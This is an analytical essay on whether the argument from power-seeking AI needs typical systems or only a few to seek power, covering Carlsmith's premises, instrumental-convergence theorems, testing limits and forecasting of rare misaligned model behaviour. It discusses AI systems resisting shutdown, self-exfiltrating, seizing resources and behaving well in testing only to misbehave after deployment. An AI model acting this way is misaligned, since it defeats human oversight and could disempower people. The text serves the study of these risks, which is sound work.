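# Whether AI catastrophe requires typical systems to seek power or only a few

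## The argument from power-seeking and what it says about how many systems

The argument from power-seeking concludes that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could permanently take control of the future away from humanity. It starts from the premise that a system which plans towards a goal will usually do better if it has more money, computing power and influence, and if nobody can switch it off. If the goal differs from the one its designers intended, the system's efforts to get these things will set it against people, and a capable enough system, or enough such systems together, might win. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out early versions in 2008 and 2012. Later statements of the argument differ, sometimes within a single text, on whether it requires the typical advanced AI system to seek power or only a few out of a great many.

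Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the argument the form that most philosophers now discuss. Joseph Carlsmith was then at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, and he wanted a version explicit enough that people could disagree with particular steps of it. He broke it into six premises about the world by 2070, each of which takes the earlier ones as given. In plain words they run:

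1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with a certain combination of abilities, which he calls APS systems.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they meet in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, collectively causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
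5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, to the point of permanently disempowering more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith's reasoning does not depend on the date. He chose it so that he and his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

### What kind of system, and what kind of behaviour

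APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. This is a lower bar than human-level ability at every task, and Carlsmith accepts that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans in this sense, unlike a thermostat. Strategic awareness means that the model of the world is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop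 people from turning it off, and would use that prediction in its plans.

An APS system can consist of several programs. Carlsmith imagines a company automating its chief executive this way. One program generates plans, another forecasts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and another splits the chosen plan into tasks. These programs pursue the company's long-term earnings only in combination. So there is no fixed way to count the "systems" in the six premises.

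The argument concerns misaligned power-seeking, which means active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price has behaved in an unintended way, but Carlsmith does not count it as misaligned because the fault was in its forecast rather than its objective. A program that runs an electrical grid, and whose faulty objectives lead it to supply only one of two towns during certain storms, is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but it is not seeking power. It would be if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries, or resisted when engineers tried to remove it from the grid. Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because other malfunctions can do only as much harm as the system's existing power allows, and the system does not resist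 being fixed.

Instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals, connects bad objectives to power-seeking. Resources, influence and continued existence give an agent more options, which makes it more likely to find one that achieves its goal, whatever that goal is. Even a system that cared only about proving mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs (example from Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

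Carlsmith's own claim is more guarded than this summary. It applies only to an APS system that already misbehaves on some inputs by planning towards problematic objectives. He thinks we should expect "in general and by default" that such a system will also seek power on some inputs. He presents this as an empirical generalisation that could have exceptions. The grid program might never consider plans that involve grabbing power, and training that penalises visible power-seeking might produce that habit. But he doubts that the habit would be easy to instil, because the system would have to keep passing over options that it knows enough to recognise as useful.

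### Full and practical alignment

Carlsmith defines two standards of alignment, because the significance of "there are inputs on which it seeks power" depends on which inputs are meant. A system is fully aligned if it shows no misaligned behaviour on any input compatible with the physics of our universe, however unlikely that input is. It is practically aligned if it shows no misaligned behaviour on any input it will actually receive. Inputs are information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, such as text typed to a chatbot. Tampering with the system's internals does not count, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal. Carlsmith also uses narrower versions of both standards that cover only power-seeking, which he calls "fully PS-aligned" and "practically PS-aligned".

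The gap between the two standards is wide. An agent can fall short of full alignment and still never misbehave, because the situation that would have tempted it never comes up. Carlsmith makes a related point about people. Most are interested in what money can do, but few devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, since the effort is great and the odds are poor. Most would still cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

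Instrumental convergence, as Carlsmith formulates it, therefore implies only that a certain kind of flawed system will fall short of *full* PS-alignment, meaning that it would seek power on at least one physically possible input. Even if this holds for nearly every APS system with bad objectives, it does not follow that nearly all of them will seek power in use, because a system will do so only if it receives such an input.

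Designers can widen the range of inputs on which the system behaves well, and they can try to keep other inputs away from it. Some inputs that cause bad behavior will turn up during testing, when developers have the best chance of noticing and correcting the problem. Others will appear only after release, when the world changes or the system gains a new capability. Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that a system behaves well in testing because being deployed would serve its objectives, in which case deployment gives it the opportunity to misbehave that it lacked in testing.

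Practical alignment covers *every* input a system actually receives, so a single failure breaks it, no matter how many good responses came before. But a single failure in a single system can be minor. One of Carlsmith's examples, which he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, is a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise still responds to human instructions. This is presumably why premise 4 sets a damage threshold of a trillion dollars, which is roughly six times what Carlsmith gives as the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far more than any ordinary malfunction would cause.

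### Where the quantity words fall

Carlsmith does not claim in any of the six premises that most APS systems seek power. Premise 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks and implies nothing about what share of developers will manage the harder one. Premise 4 concerns "some deployed" systems. Its threshold applies to the damage they do collectively, so one system could cause the whole trillion dollars of damage, or ten thousand systems could independently steal a hundred million dollars each. Premise 5 narrows this to "some of this power-seeking" and also counts the effects "in aggregate".

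His discussion of deployment fits this reading. He writes that any particular system might be unlikely to misbehave and might be able to do only limited harm, but that small risks accumulate over time and across many developers. Many uncoordinated systems could together produce a catastrophe that no single system caused. If avoiding failure takes real caution, then the more organisations can build APS systems, the more likely it is that at least one will be careless, overconfident or more willing to gamble. He also doesn't think it matters much how many systems end up in charge, since chimpanzees are disempowered relative to humans even though no single human rules the world.

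In the same report, Carlsmith gives an example of a world in which the human position would look tenuous. He supposes that "basically all" of the most capable APS systems are seeking power in misaligned ways, and that they drive most of the world's scientific and economic growth. This is a far larger claim than premise 4, and the argument does not depend on it. But a reader who remembers this example better than the premises could easily conclude that the argument is about what AI systems in general will do.

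Other authors move between the two claims more freely. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, stays closest to Carlsmith, restating his argument as the claim that "some capable AI systems" develop misaligned goals and some of those go on to seek power. Bales and colleagues introduce the problem as the worry that some AI systems will seek power, then explain it by a thesis that they say seems to suggest that "many AI systems" will. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence are too weak. He keeps the word "some" in his list of Carlsmith's premises but criticises a claim about "a wide range of intelligent agents". Bostrom had used similar wording in 2012, when he wrote that "many intelligent agents" were likely to pursue the same instrumental values. *Risks from power-seeking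 AI systems*, an introduction from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that AIs with long-term goals "may be inclined" to seek power, without using a quantity word. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts the general version in its title, but treats the step from there to catastrophe as needing further premises.

Loose wording only partly explains the drift toward claims about typical systems. Instrumental convergence appeals to something that almost all goal-directed planners share, so people who start from it tend to end up with a claim about such planners in general. If that claim is true and enough systems exist, then some systems will seek power. But some systems could also seek power for other reasons, for instance because there are very many systems and they are not all equally well made. In that case, evidence about the typical system doesn't settle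 whether some will seek power.

### Models, instances and inputs

"A few systems" is also ambiguous about what is being counted, whatever the systems' goals. Suppose a company trains one AI model and runs a million copies of it at the same time, which together handle a billion inputs a day, or a thousand each. The model is the trained set of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. An instance is one running copy. An input is one situation that an instance handles, such as a request from a customer or a reply from another program.

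A prediction that only a few systems will seek power could still cover a very large population. If the prediction is about models, and a model with a million copies is one of the few, then all million copies may seek power. Bales and colleagues list the ease of copying software among the ways AI systems could come to hold power. A population of capable AIs could grow quickly, and if its members cooperated, their numbers alone might be enough.

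If the prediction is about instances, it might mean that three of the million copies go wrong. But the copies share their weights, so whatever sets those three apart must come from something else, such as their instructions, what they have stored in memory, or what they encountered during their work.

Now suppose the prediction is about inputs, and one input in a billion leads a copy to seek power. This happens about once a day. After a year, at most 365 of the million copies have sought power, fewer than one in 2,500, so a copy picked at random would almost certainly never have done so. But most of the other copies would probably have reacted the same way to the same inputs, and by Carlsmith's definition the model they all run is not practically PS-aligned. Whether the typical system counts as a power-seeker therefore depends on whether the question is about its conduct or its dispositions.

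Philosophers and lawyers have begun to debate the right unit for their own purposes. *Where is the Mind? (2026)*, which asks what in a language model could count as an individual mind, distinguishes the model as an abstract function from the hardware that runs it and from the model as it runs in one conversation. *How to Count AIs (2026)*, which is about legal liability, proposes counting agents by identifying coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that method, a million copies with the same aims might count as far fewer than a million agents. The argument from power-seeking doesn't require choosing a single unit, as long as each claim specifies the unit it uses. Carlsmith's wording of premise 4 does this reasonably well, since it ties the failure to particular inputs that deployed systems receive.

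The argument's premise about power-seeking can then take two forms. The typical-system premise is that a randomly chosen advanced AI system, or most such systems, would seek power to a dangerous degree. The some-system premise is that at least one, or a few, of the systems people deploy will do so.

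## What each version of the premise must establish

Bostrom's 2012 definition of instrumental convergence has an inference built into it. It starts from the claim that resources, survival and the like would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, and it ends with the claim that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates these claims and adds a stronger one, which he thinks the argument from power-seeking depends on. Slightly simplified, his three claims are:

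- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

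Goal Realization concerns what would serve an agent's goal, while Goal Pursuit concerns what the agent will do. These can differ because agents usually have several goals and won't give up all the others for one. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a similar point about the downsides of pursuit in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). A billion dollars would help him get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to pursue it. He warns that "will be incentivised" blurs this difference, because it can mean either that an agent would benefit from having something or that it would be rational for the agent to go after it.

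Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about degree. Most people want some money and influence, far fewer would do serious harm to get them, and "precious few", as Thorstad puts it, seek total and permanent control over humanity. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AIs to drivers who have many different destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. The comparison supports Goal Pursuit but not the catastrophic version, because a driver doesn't need to take over the oil industry to fill the tank. Getting from refuelling to takeover requires further assumptions, such as that the journey never ends and that the driver doesn't care who else needs the petrol.

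Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, trace part of the difficulty to two senses of the word "power". In the first sense, power is being in a position to succeed however events turn out, as a chess player is when controlling the centre of the board. This helps an agent with a distant goal, and they expect an AI with goals to seek it. In the second sense, power is control over resources that people need, and its usefulness depends on the goal. They think the overwhelming majority of people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president of the United States, which would get in the way of playing professional baseball or staying out of the newspapers. They take no position on whether an advanced AI would try to take control of such resources, though it might if it saw people as a threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a material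 that people need too.

### How misaligned a system would have to be

The most common informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit relies on misalignment. It holds that people will soon deploy many AI agents with goals that humans would not want them to have, and that such agents will probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that the two steps need different amounts of misalignment. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and it would not be surprising if developers produced many systems with flaws of that size. But such a system has no obvious reason to disempower humanity. An agent that would do so must either regard human disempowerment as much less bad than it should, or value some other goal so highly that achieving it could outweigh that harm.

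Researchers have examples of training that went wrong in roughly this way. One agent, whose reward depended on how few dry tomato plants were visible, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these examples depend on very simple systems, and that none of the unintended goals comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs. He argues that more capable systems learn from a much broader range of situations and understand what people mean. He tested a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He told the model to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone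 tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

GPT-4o's answer shows that it knew what people would object to. It is weaker evidence about what would guide a model that could act on its own for weeks with access to money and computers. Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have good reason to hide it. One answer to an easy question is also mainly evidence about how a model normally behaves. Someone who holds only the some-system premise already expects this normal behaviour and worries about unusual models or inputs.

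### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the general claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each state it visits, and always follows the plan that earns the most reward. The reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, represents the agent's goal. They ask what such an agent would do under *most* reward functions. To count these functions, they take a given set of rewards and shuffle it among the states.

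A simple case shows how the counting works. Suppose the agent can either shut down, which is a single permanent state, or enter a room with two places and stay in either one for good. Suppose too that it cares only about where it ends up, and that the three end states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of the six possible orders, so the agent enters the room in the other four. If the room had 99 places, shutdown would be the best choice in only one in 100 of the possible orders.

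The theorems generalise this. Turner and colleagues define a state's power, roughly, as the reward an agent could expect to earn from that state onwards, averaged over the goals it might have. They prove that if one state offers all the options of another (allowing for relabelling), at least as many shufflings favour the state with more options as favour the other. Moving towards more options also tends to be optimal. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a dead end, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, later extended the result to agents that do not choose optimally, including any whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

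Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent's reluctance to be shut down helps explain why people could not simply switch it off if it were trying to disempower them, but does not show that it would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they offer this as an extrapolation from their results. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in their sense, so seeking it is compatible with kindness.

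Designers might use the theorem to their advantage. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the outside world, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would behave this way, the danger has an easy remedy. If they would instead not care how many states Dreamland has, because those states are all much alike, then counting states is also a poor way to predict how they would treat shutdown. A defender could answer that the real world's options, unlike Dreamland's, differ in ways that matter. But saying which differences matter requires knowing something about what the agent values, and the theorems were supposed to work without that knowledge.

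Finally, Thorstad objects to the shuffling of values itself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would prefer to rob her. If blackmail and murder were added as options, helping her would rank first in only a quarter of the possible orders. But adding these options does not make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not assign his values by shuffling. Thorstad thinks the same would hold for an intelligent system with a decent capacity to learn values and reasonably good, if imperfect, training.

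This objection undermines the step from "most reward functions" to "most systems". But it assumes that training instils roughly the right values, which people who think alignment is difficult deny. Thorstad also concedes that some humans may have had values like the swapped ones, although he denies that only luck kept him from having them. This concession does not weaken his objection to a claim about a wide range of agents, but it would matter more if the claim were about a few.

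### Agents with random goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney drops most of Turner and colleagues' assumptions about rewards and environments. He models a decision as a tree whose branches lead through further choices and chance events to final outcomes. Each plan for moving through the tree assigns a probability to every outcome, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. On his account, an agent is more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He then considers agents that maximise expected utility, with goals drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome and rules none out.

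If one branch offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the branch with more lotteries. If that branch extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as having a general-purpose resource like money might, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Survival usually meets one of these conditions, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and bring about roughly what would have happened if it had died.

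But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will do. His proof compares two kinds of influence. In a case with ten possible outcomes, one branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other branch lets it raise any one outcome's probability to one in four, leaving each of the rest at one in twelve. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster will take the first branch, where it can rule the disaster out. An agent that wants only one particular outcome will take the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is one in four instead of one in nine. Which choice is more common depends on how many agents of each kind there are, which is unknown if their goals are unknown.

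Gallow also assumes random goals but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He finds that instrumental rationality favours acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the agent's desires, and acts that lead to more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. An earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, gives the example of an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things equal, an agent with random desires that picks a complete plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to stay safe, because far more of the available plans begin with playing.

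A commenter on the draft objected that in a more realistic environment most random agents would start by improving their technology or gathering resources, because these would give them more control later. Gallow replied that he did not know. A step that opens up further choices leads to more plans, which counts in its favour, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. The commenter then argued that Gallow had compared the wrong things, because a random agent may be equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans even if nearly all the *best* plans begin with the same step, such as improving one's technology.

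Gallow and Tarsney differ partly in what they let an agent care about. Gallow's agent can care about how it reaches an outcome. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike interrupting its work to seize more computers, even if it would end up with more digits. Tarsney's formal results concern agents that care only about final outcomes, so a more powerful position can offer everything a weaker one does. He acknowledges that an agent might simply dislike seeking power, but adds that if we know nothing about its preferences, the agent is just as likely to enjoy seeking power.

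### From possible goals to trained systems

Nobody expects developers to choose an AI's goals at random. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think that real systems' goals are random, or nearly so. Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument, but remarks that a system trained for some task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), similarly states that the theory applies to trained systems only insofar as they learn to optimise the reward function used in training. Even then, the theory describes most of the reward functions developers could choose, which may not include the one they do choose.

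The researcher Ben Garfinkel has illustrated the problem using the parts of a car. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange them produce a car, yet people build cars all the time. Factories don't pick an arrangement at random, so that fraction is a poor guide to how often they succeed. Similarly, even if the great majority of possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, it doesn't follow that most trained systems will have such goals.

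Carmakers have some advantages that AI developers may lack. They can inspect every part, they know what a finished car should do, and a car with a bad gearbox does not perform better because it is being tested. The analogy therefore refutes an inference but does not show that training works. It also applies much better to the typical product than to the exceptions. Reliable factories still sell a few cars with faulty brakes, and counting the possible arrangements of parts is not a sensible way to estimate how many.

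### Whether the argument needs a wide range of agents

The premise Thorstad takes from Carlsmith is only that "some" misaligned systems will seek power, but he holds that the argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is about a wide range of agents. A defender can reply that the premise requires less than this. If two reckless systems out of ten thousand could disempower humanity, the danger would remain even if the other 9,998 had no interest in doing so. On this view, Thorstad's objections to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit could all be correct without defeating the argument.

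He has a good reply, though, which is that he is targeting the argument people usually give for the premise. That argument is that power is useful for almost any goal, so capable agents in general will tend to seek it. Anyone who claims only that some systems will seek power gives up that reasoning, or at least its conclusion, and needs another reason to think that the chance of even one such system is more than negligible. Showing that a power-seeking system is possible isn't enough, since a system that wanted to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron is also possible.

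A defender of the some-system premise must also show that at least one system would be willing to go far enough in seeking power to contribute to a catastrophe. Replacing "a wide range of agents" with "some agents" lowers the number of systems that must seek power, but not the amount of power they must seek. A system that acquires a bit more computing time than its designers intended has sought power, but nothing terrible follows if a few systems do this.

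Both sides can use the comparison with humans. If "precious few" people seek global power, then ordinary intelligence and ordinary goals don't lead to it, even though it would help with many of those goals. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people wouldn't want to rule the world even if they expected to succeed. This is evidence against assuming that the typical planner would seek global power.

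Still, some people have wanted to rule everyone they could reach, and they did harm despite being rare. Carlsmith adds that human restraint depends heavily on circumstances. People have roughly the same abilities as their peers, face social and legal penalties, and mostly accept ethical limits on what they may do to get ahead. An AI with far greater abilities than anyone around it would lack at least one of these restraints. The comparison with humans therefore supports the claim that a few members of a large population will seek extreme power. But it gives no example of a few gaining permanent control over everyone else, because the rest of humanity resisted or outlived those who tried.

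### "Some" and "most"

A defender of the premise can easily mix up its two versions, arguing that a few systems would seek power and then relying on the claim that typical systems would. Suppose a critic says that the AI systems she uses seem to do their work without seeking power. The defender answers that the argument needs only a few exceptions, and she grants the point. Later she suggests using other AI systems to catch the exceptions. The defender replies that this would be hopeless, because any advanced AI would have its own reasons to seek power and so could not be trusted as a guard. That reply needs the typical-system premise, or some special reason to think that the guards would fail along with the systems they are guarding.

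Gallow accuses people of something similar when they argue that power would be valuable to an AI and conclude that the AI will pursue it. He calls this a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a weak claim when challenged but otherwise relying on a stronger one. Retreating from "most" to "some" is legitimate as long as the rest of the argument relies only on "some". Someone who makes the weaker claim can't assume that the next system built will be dangerous, or that AI systems in general will side with those that seek power.

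Critics can make the opposite mistake of concluding that catastrophe is unlikely after showing only that most systems probably won't seek catastrophic power. Thorstad mostly avoids this, since his stated conclusion is only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

A subtler confusion involves the word "probably". "Probably some system will seek power" sounds much like "some system probably will". Suppose a lottery sells a million tickets and will probably have a winner. It would be wrong to say that there is a ticket that will probably win. If S(x) means that system x seeks power to a dangerous degree, the claims are:

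- *Probably some system will*: P(at least one x has S(x)) > ½
- *Some system probably will*: for at least one x, P(S(x)) > ½

If a particular system will probably seek power, then probably at least one system will, but the reverse does not follow. The some-system premise needs only the weaker claim that probably at least one system will seek power, so a critic cannot refute it by showing that each system individually would probably not. A defender who has established only this weaker claim has no grounds for predicting that any particular system will seek power.

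Published estimates are not always clear about which claim they concern. Levinstein and Rushing put the probability that "an advanced AGI system" will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25 per cent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI with at least human-level ability across most tasks.) If this is the chance for each system, the chance that at least one of several does so could be much higher. If it is the chance that at least one system ever does so, it already accounts for the number of systems.

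The distinction between typical systems and a few disappears when only one system matters. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will show power-seeking tendencies "would be more than enough to worry about". If that agent has no rivals, the probability that it seeks power is the probability that some system does. The case for worry still does not require that most such agents would seek power, because a probability well below one half would be alarming enough.

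### Which results bear on the some-system premise

The formal result that bears most directly on "some" comes from a paper that is sceptical about "most". Gallow proves that if an agent's desires are random, and it can care about how it reaches an outcome as well as which outcome it reaches, then there is a minimum probability that it will choose any given act. The minimum is 25 per cent when three acts are possible and 12.5 per cent when four are. An act has an even chance of being better than any single rival, and an act that beats one rival is more likely to beat the others, because it is probably a good act by the agent's standards. With two rivals, the chance of beating both is therefore at least a half times a half.

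So if such an agent could disempower humanity, there would be some chance that it would do so, even without a general tendency to seek power. But the minimum chance halves with each additional act available to the agent. With 11 acts it is about one in 1,000, and a real agent has far more than 11 options. The minimum is also the same for every act, whether that is seizing the world's power stations or dancing. And the result assumes that the agent's desires are random, which the car-parts point gives reason to doubt.

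Tarsney's incompleteness result matters less when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. He argues that most agents that maximise expected utility would find such power tempting, unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very large downsides. If future AIs live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for such power, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what they will do. This suggests that the systems to worry about are the few with a realistic chance of taking over, whatever the typical system is like. The argument gives no probability that any of those few will have goals that make takeover attractive.

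Turner and colleagues' theorems would support the some-system premise if training drew goals more or less at random, because many systems would then resist shutdown and some might go further. Without that assumption, the theorems add little support. In objecting to them, Thorstad gives good reasons not to expect power-seeking from a system whose training went reasonably well, but these reasons do little to rule out power-seeking by an occasional system whose training went badly.

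The examples of unintended goals, such as the agent that hoarded keys, are more relevant to the claim about some systems than to the claim about most. A few cases can show that training sometimes produces goals nobody wanted, but not that it usually does. None of these examples shows a system with goals on the scale the premise requires, so a defender of the some-system premise still needs to estimate how often trained systems, as opposed to randomly chosen ones, would develop such goals. The more systems there are, the lower this per-system probability can be and still matter.

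## How the number of systems and inputs changes the probability needed

Suppose that people deploy N advanced AI systems, and that each has the same probability p of seeking power to a dangerous degree while it is in use. Any one system then has a probability of 1 − p of not doing so. If the systems are independent, so that learning how one behaves gives no information about the rest, the probability that none of them seeks power is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one does is therefore:

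1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million and N is a million, the chance of at least one power-seeker is about 63 per cent. It is below 100 per cent even though the average number of power-seekers is one, because there would be none about 37 per cent of the time and two or more about 26 per cent of the time. When N × p is much smaller than 1, the chance of at least one is almost exactly N × p, so for 10,000 systems with the same p it is about 1 per cent.

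The formula also works backwards, from an overall risk to the per-system probability that would produce it:

| Number of independent systems | p for a 10% chance of at least one | p for a 50% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 9.5 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion |

The claim that most systems would seek power requires p, the probability that a given system does so, to be above one half, however many systems there are. With a million independent systems, a p of about 1 in 1.4 million is enough that at least one will probably seek power. The some-system premise could therefore be true even if the typical system were hundreds of thousands of times less likely to seek power than the typical-system premise implies.

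Real systems will not all have the same p, so the calculation must use each system's own value, and the worst systems can account for most of the risk. One carelessly built system with a 10 per cent chance of seeking power adds as much risk as about 105,000 systems with a chance of one in a million each. This supports Carlsmith's point that the number of organisations matters because one of them may be careless. A survey of well-made systems could therefore miss most of the risk.

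N should count different things depending on what causes the failure. If training settles whether a model will seek power, N is the number of separately trained models, since copies of one model would tend to fail together. With 50 such models, a 10 per cent chance of at least one power-seeker requires a p of about 1 in 475, which is a much stronger claim than one in millions. If an unusual input triggers the failure, N is the number of inputs, which can be enormous. A model that handles a billion inputs a day, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of seeking power on each, has about a 31 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a year. But most inputs, such as a request for a soup recipe, give a chatbot no opportunity to seize power and should not count towards N, so usage figures greatly overstate it.

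### What testing can exclude

Suppose a developer puts a system through 10,000 trials and it never seeks power. If p were 3 in 10,000 per trial, the chance of this would be 0.9997 to the power of 10,000, or about 5 per cent. So the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because n trials without a failure give an upper bound of roughly 3/n. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce about 300 failures in a million uses, but the test results are also compatible with none.

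It is far easier to rule out that most systems would seek power than to rule out that a few would. If more than half of all systems would seek power in a given situation, the chance that five systems picked at random would all behave well in it is less than 1 in 32. A handful of good results is therefore enough to cast doubt on the premise that typical systems seek power, at least in situations like those tested.

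Ruling out even one failure takes more testing than most developers could run. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of any failure in a million uses is below 10 per cent, a developer would need about 28 million trials without a failure. At any scale, that is about 28 clean trials for every later use. Wu and Hilton (2025), of the Alignment Research Center, describe the same limit in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, where they note that drawing n inputs and counting failures is a poor way to detect probabilities below 1/n. They study ways to estimate such probabilities without waiting for a failure.

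The bound also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Carlsmith considers it possible that a system would behave well in tests because being deployed would serve its objectives. In that case, even 28 million clean trials would be little evidence of how it behaves after deployment. But the 300 failures are only what the tests cannot rule out, so a claim that failures will happen needs other evidence.

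### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

One kind of evidence is how close a system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to predict what a model will do over many more queries than anyone has tested. Most of them work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the probability that the model's answer to it will show the behaviour in question. Two queries might both draw a refusal the first time, yet one might have a one-in-ten chance of drawing a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. The researchers then define three measures of risk for n queries:

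- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as one half.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of getting at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once.

Aggregate risk uses the same at-least-one formula, but with a different p for each query. It can be high even when the worst-query risk is low, because small probabilities add up across many queries. Jones and colleagues found such cases in their tests on harmful instructions.

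Their forecasts rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. If so, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to rarer queries.

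Suppose, for example, that the highest elicitation probability among 100 queries is 1 in 10,000 (10^−4), and the highest among 1,000 queries is 1 in 100 (10^−2). Multiplying the number of queries by ten halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the highest probability will be 1 in 10 among 10,000 queries and nearly 1 in 3 among 100,000. A developer who stopped at 1,000 queries would have seen none with an elicitation probability above 1 in 100.

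The researchers first tried the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close.

They then studied three kinds of misaligned action: power-seeking, in which a model increases its own power; self-preservation, in which it avoids being taken offline; and self-exfiltration, in which it moves its weights or other important information elsewhere. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a user's first message. Each prompt gave the model a particular personality and made it an assistant in some field, such as sales or medicine. Under each prompt,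 the model answered questions that offered one misaligned action and one acceptable one. In an example from Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, "create new policies" counts as the power-seeking choice and "analyze the existing policies" as the aligned one.

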